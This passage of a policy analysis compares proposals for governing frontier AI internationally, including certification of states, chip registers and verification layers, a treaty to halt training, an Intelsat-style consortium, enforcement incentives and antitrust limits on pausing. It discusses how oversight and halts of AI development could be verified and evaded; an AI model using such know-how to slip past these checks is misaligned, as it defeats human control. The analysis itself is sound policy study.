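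Cross-border harm matters mostly for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a release would bring its home country $10 billion in benefits and $4 billion in expected losses, while people abroad would get no benefit and bear another $20 billion in expected losses. The home country would expect a net gain of $6 billion, but the world as a whole would expect a net loss of $14 billion. A national legislature has little reason to count losses abroad, so some limit on risk has to come from an agreement between states.

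Developers could use regulatory arbitrage to avoid minimum standards or halts by moving to countries with weaker rules. Preventing a stopped developer from continuing abroad requires matching rules only in the few countries where frontier training is practical. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international governance to concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because nobody else can afford the infrastructure.

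Uneven capacity is mainly a problem for verification. Even the American testing centre is short of money, and Sierra Leone, which signed a declaration on AI safety in November, is unlikely to build a better one. It could instead use an international body's testers or Britain's, which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered to other countries.

Interoperability matters most for test methods and incident reports. Ten countries that want to recognise one another's test results need either 45 bilateral agreements or one agreement that all ten join.

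These factors give little reason to move decisions about ordinary halts to an international body, since it would probably be slower than a developer or a national regulator. The two situations in which its power to halt would matter are when a government refuses to stop its own developer and when a halt in one country makes sense only if others stop too.

### Certifying states instead of companies

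Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organisation would set minimum standards for how states regulate AI, check whether each state meets them, and certify those that do. The certified states would then regulate the companies, and the organisation would not certify companies itself.

Certified states would enforce the standards by refusing to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states. A government could still ignore the standards, but its companies would lose customers and access to chips.

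Suppose the standard requires a national regulator to be able to examine any frontier model before release and block it. A country that relies on voluntary testing would fail, even if all its developers had behaved well. The United States would have failed in December 2026.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regimes and a separate Secure Chips Agreement to deny the most advanced chips to any state without a certified regime. He would build the agency in stages from the existing network of government AI institutes, starting with joint tests of models and only later trying inspections of data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

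Belfield was writing in September 2024, when a US executive order required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield's plan relies on domestic rules that an international body can inspect, and federal rules in the United States, the most important country, have since become weaker.

### What happens to a state that fails

Civil aviation already divides these powers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote of its council, and a state that cannot meet one must declare the difference. Since 1999 ICAO has audited whether states have the laws, inspectors and licensing systems to supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft. If it finds a serious gap, it publishes a warning, and other governments decide what to do.

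Thailand's aviation regulator failed an ICAO audit in 2015. Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published its warning in June, and in December the United States barred Thai carriers from starting new services there. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, after Thailand had re-examined its airlines, but the American restriction lasted until 2025. These restrictions penalized airlines for their regulator's failings. This is hard on a careful airline, but it gives the whole industry a reason to want a competent regulator.

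The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, does similar work against money laundering. Experts from other governments review a country's laws and how well they work, and the members decide by consensus how to respond. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and gives them a plan to fix those weaknesses. It asks governments to apply countermeasures against the worst cases, such as North Korea. Banks check customers from listed countries more closely, and some investors leave. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

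The FATF treats large countries more gently. In 2016 its reviewers rated the United States "non-compliant" on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. An AI body would face this problem more severely, because the United States and China matter far more than other countries. Refusing either of them a certificate might break up the scheme, but certifying one that didn't meet the standard would make the scheme worthless.

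An audit of a regulator can also miss what the regulator misses. The FAA was one of the world's most respected aviation authorities while Boeing's employees were keeping test results from it. An AI body that only read laws and interviewed officials could fail to notice that developers were hiding results from a national regulator, so it should rerun a sample of the regulator's tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

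The proposed sanctions have weaknesses too. A ban on imports would be difficult to apply because almost any product may soon contain some code written by an AI, and anyone can download a model with published weights without going through customs. Withholding chips is simpler, but it works only on countries that need to import them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of the American H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If so, the threat of withholding chips is effective for now, but it will stop working once China can supply itself.

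### How nuclear inspectors divide the work

Nuclear safeguards go further than audits of regulators, because the inspectors visit the plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections to show that they are not making any. The company that runs a reactor measures its nuclear material. The state keeps national accounts and reports them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the figures with their own measurements, seals and cameras. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, within about a month.

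Some regions add their own inspectorate to the IAEA's. Euratom, the European nuclear community, has inspectors who share visits and equipment with the IAEA. Brazil and Argentina, which had each run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991, and each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. As former rivals, they have good reason to inspect each other thoroughly. The IAEA also inspects both countries and draws its own conclusions, in case they become too lenient with each other.

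This division of labour would suit AI quite well. Developers could keep the first set of records, and national institutes could check them. American and Chinese inspectors could visit each other's data centres alongside a neutral team, though how much they learned would depend on what they counted.

| Feature of nuclear safeguards | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A few suppliers, so tracking can start at the factory | Carries over | Does not: anyone who has the weights can copy them |
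| Accounts that have to balance | Carries over: chips made should equal chips in use, in storage or scrapped | Does not: a theft leaves the original in place |
| A fixed quantity that signals danger | Only for a while, since training becomes more efficient | Does not: ability matters, and size is a poor guide to it |
| Seals and cameras | Partly: they show where a chip is, but not what it is computing | Partly: a hash shows whether a known model has changed |

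Supply is even more concentrated for chips than for nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A register of chips would also make sampling effective. If 1% of the registered chips have gone missing, inspectors who look for 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

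The register would cover only declared chips. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites and missed its secret weapons programme. Many states later agreed to give the agency wider access. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and someone would have to find them before the register's accounts could start.

The comparison between nuclear and AI oversight is weakest on which countries must accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept the inspections it imposes on other members. With AI, the leading powers are the ones that most need inspecting. The IAEA also cannot shut down a plant. Its 35-member board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear states each have a veto. If an AI agency copied this procedure, the United States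 and China, the two countries that matter most in AI, could each block action against themselves.

### Who would check chips and models

Recent proposals give the checks to several groups, so a treaty does not depend on one inspectorate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested.

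In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add a role for intelligence agencies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their proposed treaty assumes that the United States and China will not trust each other, so it supports each country's own efforts to verify the other's compliance as well as a shared technical body.

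Nine governments signed a much lighter arrangement in Paris in November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) assigns checks to developers, independent evaluators and national authorities, but creates no international inspectorate.

| Who checks | What they would do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Give each chip an identity for an international register | Belfield |
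| Data-centre owners | Report how customers use large groups of chips | Belfield |
| National authorities | Audit those reports and oversee developers' compliance | Belfield; the Paris declaration |
| Independent evaluators | Test models and compare the results in a standard format | The Paris declaration |
| Treaty monitors | Confirm that chips are doing only permitted work | Baker and colleagues; Scher and colleagues |
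| Intelligence agencies | Look for undeclared chips, using supply records and power consumption | Scher and colleagues |
| Employees | Answer inspectors' questions and report violations confidentially | Baker and colleagues; Scher and colleagues |

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each of six layers has a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 88%. If three of the layers always succeed or fail together because they draw on the same staff, that chance falls to 76%.

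After a violation is found, someone still has to declare it. A company can dispute a whistleblower's account, and a government may not want to reveal how its spies learned of a hidden data centre. A technical body with staff from both countries could at least examine the same evidence and publish what they agree on.

### A forum led by the United States

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced projects. This body would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict the use of some models. Altman has also proposed a forum that would provide outside certification but be led by the United States. Hassabis also hopes that an American body can grow into an international one.

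American leadership could mean anything from chairing the meetings to holding a veto. If the United States were one of ten countries with one vote each, and a standard needed seven votes, the other nine could adopt a rule it disliked. With a veto, it could protect OpenAI or Google from any rule it considered too costly. The veto would make Congress more likely to accept the arrangement, but it would also make other countries less likely to trust the certificate.

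Before a certificate could stop anything, governments would have to make it a condition for selling a model, buying chips or renting computing power, so the power to halt would stay with them. An American-led forum has an advantage because American companies supply much of the world's AI equipment, so a condition set by the US government would reach far beyond the United States.

The main objection to a forum led by the United States is a conflict of interest, because most of the developers that need certifying are American and the US government wants them to win. Washington may also not want to lead it. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes any form of global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Washington might accept a forum that it regarded as a way to export American standards, but other governments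 would then have good reason to stay away.

### A treaty to stop

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they say could take decades. Their proposed treaty would forbid any training run above 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a hundred times lower than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, which is over the treaty's limit.

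Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. A thousand such chips would reach the upper limit in about 29 days. A hundred would need more than nine months to reach it, but would pass the lower limit in three days, so the monitors would have to track even small groups of chips.

Like the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the treaty's limit would weaken as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years a run of about 1.25 × 10^23 would match an earlier run of 10^24. The treaty therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and anything that would make violations harder to detect. These restrictions are much harder to verify because people can develop ideas without a data centre. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

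An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and could admit other powerful states later. If the two founders have equal votes, either could block a new member or keep the halt in place. That makes the halt hard to lift, which is sensible if the danger is permanent, but one government could also prolong it for fear of falling behind afterwards.

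This is the strongest halt power in any of the proposals. It would take effect before training starts and apply to every developer at once. Member states would pressure outsiders with sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and would "disrupt" dangerous development if those failed. People could still use existing models, so countries would still need ordinary safety rules for them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful new abilities and America's technological lead, burden industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule. The last drawback seems the most serious, because two governments, one of them a one-party state, would control a field of research with the help of their intelligence services, and most of the world would have no vote. Scher and colleagues think the present race creates a greater risk of authoritarianism,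 and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Whether someone would accept a great deal of surveillance to reduce that chance probably depends on whether they put it at 10% or at one in ten thousand, and arguments about the treaty's design cannot settle that disagreement.

They include both countries because they estimate that an American halt would last perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They also estimate that if only these two countries halted, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years. They concede that the political will is missing for now, so they also set out a staged version that starts from existing arrangements.

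### One project in place of several

A joint project would remove the competition between developers by merging them into one organisation. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one international body develop advanced AI and that everyone else be banned from doing so. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects.

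Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. Cost is another argument for it. He calculates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, which he considers possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. He acknowledges that this argument would weaken if computing power stopped being the main source of progress.

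People often compare a joint AI project with CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that a commercial precedent is better because most uses of AI will be commercial. Intelsat was an international consortium that built and ran communications satellites. It began in 1964 under an interim agreement and had a satellite in orbit the next year.

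Intelsat's members voted according to their investment. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, and it started with 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, or 73.5% in all. The United States could therefore block any important decision, but even with Britain's 8.4% it needed a third country to pass one.

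That rule would give allies real influence over an AI project without asking Washington to accept being outvoted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could hold shares or work as contractors, much as Comsat did. Comsat's position also shows the danger of combining the two roles. It was both the largest shareholder and the manager of the satellites, and other members pressed for a change. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, gradually moved management to Intelsat's own staff.

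The board of a joint project could stop training without benefiting a rival inside the alliance. But the board would be judging its own work, as each developer does now, and on a larger scale. The project's members would have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and would want results. The project would therefore need a separate inspectorate, preferably with a legal right to halt it and with staff from countries that had not invested.

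Countries outside a joint project may also set up their own. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite systems did little harm, but if an American-led AI consortium prompted a Chinese one, a single, better-funded race would replace several smaller ones.

### Where Chinese developers would stand

| Model | Who votes | Who can halt | Chinese developers |
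|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Member states; ICAO's council needs two-thirds to adopt a standard | Each state, over its own developers | Answer to Beijing, which needs the certificate |
| US-led forum | Depends on whether American leadership includes a veto | Governments that require the certificate | Would need approval from a body led by a rival government |
| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China at first | The coalition, before training begins | Face the same limits as American ones |
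| Allied joint project | Perhaps by investment, as at Intelsat | The project's board, over its own work | Stay outside at first; Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last stage |
| Single worldwide consortium | The participating states | The consortium, with a ban on other projects | Give up separate frontier work; could take part if China joins |

Certification requires the least of China. Foreign auditors would examine its regulators and would not have to see the weights of a DeepSeek model, access that Chatham House thinks Beijing could never allow. China already regulates public AI services, so it has officials and procedures for the auditors to examine. But Washington would learn little about a secret military project from an audit of regulators.

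MIRI's treaty requires far more of Chinese developers but gives their government equal control. Beijing may prefer this to a forum in which Chinese companies follow rules written in Washington. An allied project would offer China nothing until late, and by then China would have had years to build an alternative.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less than any of these models requires. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened political leaders, researchers and executives, mostly by video. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments that signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

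The countries and companies that did not sign matter more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU has the strongest legal powers over AI models. BetaKit reports that the declaration remains open to new signatories.

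Developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. That covers the stage at which the July attack happened, but each company controls the shutdown of its own models. The signatories also promised to publish evaluation results in a common format and to share warnings of serious incidents. The declaration requires strict compliance with standards that national authorities have set or recognised. A company whose government has set or recognised none may have little to comply with, and Stanciuc points out that there are no shared limits on risk.

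Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the declaration, but it would not work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about compliance. The common format could still be useful, because a later treaty would need comparable test results and governments can start producing them now.

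Britain wants to go further through the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check them, and AI serves the public while staying out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

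The G20 decides by consensus, so any member can weaken the compact, and it has no inspectors, so no one could verify compliance without a new body. The timetable is also slow, as leaders would not ratify the agreement until they meet in Manchester in November 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham himself accepts the world cannot wait that long to act. Yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says his government is putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. A country that hopes to certify others would be more convincing if it had such a law itself.

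In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before he left for China, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

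Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump announced that the two countries would also create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would start. The announcement is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech against global regulation. He may prefer a deal between two leaders to an institution with rules. That preference would rule out most of the certification schemes but perhaps not a limited treaty with China.

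The two governments also still disagree over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers and give Washington something to offer in exchange for inspections. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which would be harder to track in an international register. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents are expected to meet again in Miami, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

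## Enforcing decisions against members

Any shared body, whether a treaty council, a federal agency or an association of developers, will sometimes give orders that are expensive to follow. A developer that ignores an order while its rivals obey may gain a lead worth more than the penalty. Senior people at the companies know this. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In it, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

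Appeals alone have not overcome the competitive pressure on labs to keep training. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter, signed by tens of thousands of people, asking every lab to pause training runs for six months. No lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow, according to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

### When breaking a rule pays

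A simple game theory model shows what would make a developer comply. Suppose several developers agree on a rule and each decide every round, say every three months, whether to keep it. Let T be a developer's gain in a round when it secretly breaks the rule, R its gain when everyone complies, and P its gain in each round after cooperation has collapsed, with T > R > P. Inspectors catch a violation with probability p in each round. The developer multiplies the value of the next round by a weight δ, so if δ is 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now.

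Assume that a violator keeps violating until inspectors catch it, that it keeps T for the round in which they do, and that cooperation then ends for good. A developer that always complies gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Call the value of violating V. The violator gets T now. In the next round it either faces collapse, with probability p, or is back where it started:

V = T + δ[p × P/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × V]

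Solving for V gives:

V = [T + δpP/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)]

Complying is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ V. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and by [1 − δ(1 − p)] turns this into:

R(1 − δ + δp) ≥ T(1 − δ) + δpP

Collecting the terms in δ gives the condition for compliance:

δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + p(R − P)]

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator adds to that gain the loss per round after a collapse, multiplied by the chance of detection. A body with weak inspectors therefore needs unusually patient members. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a developer complies if its weight on the next round is at least 0.5 when detection is certain. That threshold rises to 0.8 if inspectors catch a quarter of violations in each round, and to 0.95 if they catch one in twenty.

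A fine can replace some of that patience. If the chance of detection, p, is 0.25 and a violator caught in a round pays a fine of 4 at once, the expected fine is 1 per round and the required patience falls from 0.8 to 0.67. A fine of 8 makes cheating unprofitable even for a developer that ignores the future. In general, deterring such a developer requires a fine equal to the immediate gain divided by the chance of detection.

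Future penalties deter little if a single lead could be decisive. Suppose a secret training run produces a model that speeds up all of a developer's later research, so that T is 50 instead of 5. Even with certain detection, the bar rises to 0.96. If the winner also does as well after cooperation collapses as it did before, R − P is zero, the bar is 1, and no developer that discounts the future at all will comply. A shared body worried about a decisive lead has to prevent the violation or stop it early, because a company penalized two years later may no longer need anyone's cooperation.

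Another weakness of the model is that a collapse of the agreement also punishes the developers that kept the rule. If one company cheats and the other five would each lose 2 per round by abandoning the agreement, those five have good reason to forgive the cheat, and the cheat may foresee this. A threatened penalty is easier to believe if it hurts only the violator.

### Who controls each lever

| Lever | Who controls it | How fast it works | Main limit |
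|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Evaluators, employees, journalists | Days, if evaluators may publish | Attention fades |
| Expulsion | The shared body | Days to months | Hurts only if membership is valuable |
| Fines | Regulators and courts, or the body by contract | Months to years | A rich developer can pay |
| Loss of market access | Governments; large customers | Hours under an existing power | Internal use can continue |
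| Insurance | Insurers | Usually at the yearly renewal | A developer may go without cover unless the law requires it |
| Liability | Injured people and courts | Years | Somebody must first suffer harm |
| Cloud and chip supply | Suppliers, or governments through export controls | Minutes to hours for cloud; months for chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Court orders | Judges, at the request of a government or injured party | Hours or days for a temporary order | The applicant needs evidence at the start |

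Fines are the most familiar of these penalties and probably too small. Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $2 billion to a developer and inspectors have a 25% chance of catching it. The fine would have to be $8 billion to offset the developer's gain on average. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day for one violation would reach $365 million after a year. The EU caps fines at 3% of revenue, so a fine could reach $8 billion only for a company with revenue of about $267 billion, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic earns.

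Only a court order or the loss of market access or cloud supply can stop a developer before it has secured its advantage. The June order against Anthropic took effect on the day it arrived, but such an order does little about a model that a company uses only internally. When Amodei called that month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of using strict rules to protect its own position.

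Cloud companies could also stop internal use by cutting off the computers it runs on. They have little incentive to, since Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. Google also competes with the companies that rent its chips, so it could abuse a rule that let it cut them off on its own judgment. Suppliers should therefore cut off a developer only when someone else orders it. They can't cut off a developer that runs its own data centres, although it will eventually need new chips.

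Unlike any of the private levers, a court order is backed by the threat of contempt of court. If a company disobeys, the judge can fine it for every day of delay or jail the executives responsible. The penalty can keep rising until the company obeys, so the judge doesn't have to estimate in advance how much the company would gain by disobeying.

Insurance and liability act too slowly to stop a particular training run, but they change what executives plan for. A developer that expects its premium to double after a bad audit has a reason to fix faults before the audit.

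### Starting gently and escalating

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should arrange its enforcement measures in a pyramid, from mild to severe. Most of the regulator's work happens at the base, where it tries to persuade companies to comply. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then brings a criminal case, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when the company reforms.

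The argument for starting gently and escalating is that companies break rules for different reasons. Some made an honest mistake, some are badly run, and some have calculated that breaking the rule is profitable. If a regulator punishes every company immediately, willing companies become resentful, hide problems and fight every request. But persuasion alone won't stop companies that expect to profit from breaking the rule. Escalating gradually lets the regulator treat each company according to how it responds, without having to guess its motives beforehand.

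Closure, at the top of the pyramid, has much of its effect without being used, because a company that knows the regulator can close it down will take a letter seriously. The steps in between are just as necessary. If a regulator can only send letters or close companies, everyone knows it will not close one over a late report, so companies have less reason to take its letters seriously.

The strongest sanction available to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be expulsion, which is weak because membership is voluntary. For a developer that files incident reports late, a workable series of sanctions might start with a private letter, followed by a published notice, monthly inspections at the developer's expense, a fine, suspension of its certificate and finally an application to a court. Different organisations would control different steps, so they would have to agree beforehand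 when each takes over.

Like Ostrom's graduated sanctions, escalation assumes that the regulator will get another chance, so it is no substitute for an emergency halt.

### What the nuclear operators built

American nuclear utilities police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident had shown every utility that a badly run plant elsewhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, takes its title from this shared risk.

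INPO sends a team to each nuclear plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know what good operation looks like and take ideas home. They watch people work for about two weeks, then give the plant a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO presents the ratings at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a poorly rated company has to face peers who know that his plant endangers theirs.

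A poor INPO rating can cost a utility money as well as embarrass it. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Price-Anderson Act also makes the utilities share the cost of a serious accident. If the damage exceeds the plant's insurance, every reactor owner in the country can owe more than $150 million per reactor.

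The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut a plant, backs up the peer pressure applied by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed that backing. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board in January 1988, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked on the board once the plant was earning nothing and only the NRC could let it reopen.

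Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, operators gained experience, and no group of similar plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. Peer review also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had grown for years while both INPO and the NRC were overseeing the plant.

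AI developers share the condition that gave INPO its start, since an accident at one can bring rules for all. Most of the others are missing:

- Utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything useful for taking its customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal.
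- Reactors are alike enough for inspectors to agree on good practice. Developers still disagree about how to test for deception.
- A utility needs a licence to run its reactor. No American developer needs one to train a model.
- Utilities pay for one another's accidents through the insurer and the Price-Anderson Act. OpenAI's rivals paid nothing for the break-in at Hugging Face.

The first two differences will be hard to change. Neutral evaluators could do the inspections that rivals cannot, but the inspections would lose the practical knowledge that visiting engineers bring. Congress could remove the other two differences. If it required six developers to contribute up to $500 million each after a disaster caused by any one of them, every chief executive would have a financial reason to ask about the others' ratings, and victims would have access to up to $3 billion.

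Offshore drilling shows how an attempt to copy INPO can go wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the presidential commission that investigated it recommended a similar institute, independent of the industry's main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. The oil companies instead set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside that group.

### Competition law and agreements to pause

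Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the motive, and call these illegal per se. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop making and releasing products.

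The legal risk of an agreement to pause grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead reviews the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed and finds little risk when each developer decides for itself. Separate contracts with one common auditor are easier to defend than a joint contract, but a failed test at one company would still hold back another's products. The features that make a pause enforceable, such as a binding promise, inspections and penalties for leaving, also prove that an agreement exists.

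Safety may not be an accepted defence, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices led to dangerous buildings. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because the people at risk from AI are mostly not customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the years of litigation before any such ruling. Successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum. If subscribers showed that a slowdown had cost them $1 billion, a single participating developer could owe $3 billion.

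On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the other companies' leaders joined the agreement by endorsing the essay the day it was published. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down alone and, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), acknowledge the possible risks of AI. They will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and a few approving posts may not be enough.

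Over the year, federal officials invited questions about competition law but discouraged requests for an exemption from it. On 23 February the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of that law, began asking the public what new guidance on collaboration between competitors should say, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said he wanted the United States to be an AI "giant" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating.

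In his essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, answered on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination would protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who by then ran antitrust at the Justice Department, said the department might update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He promised a meeting to any lab with a concern and said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

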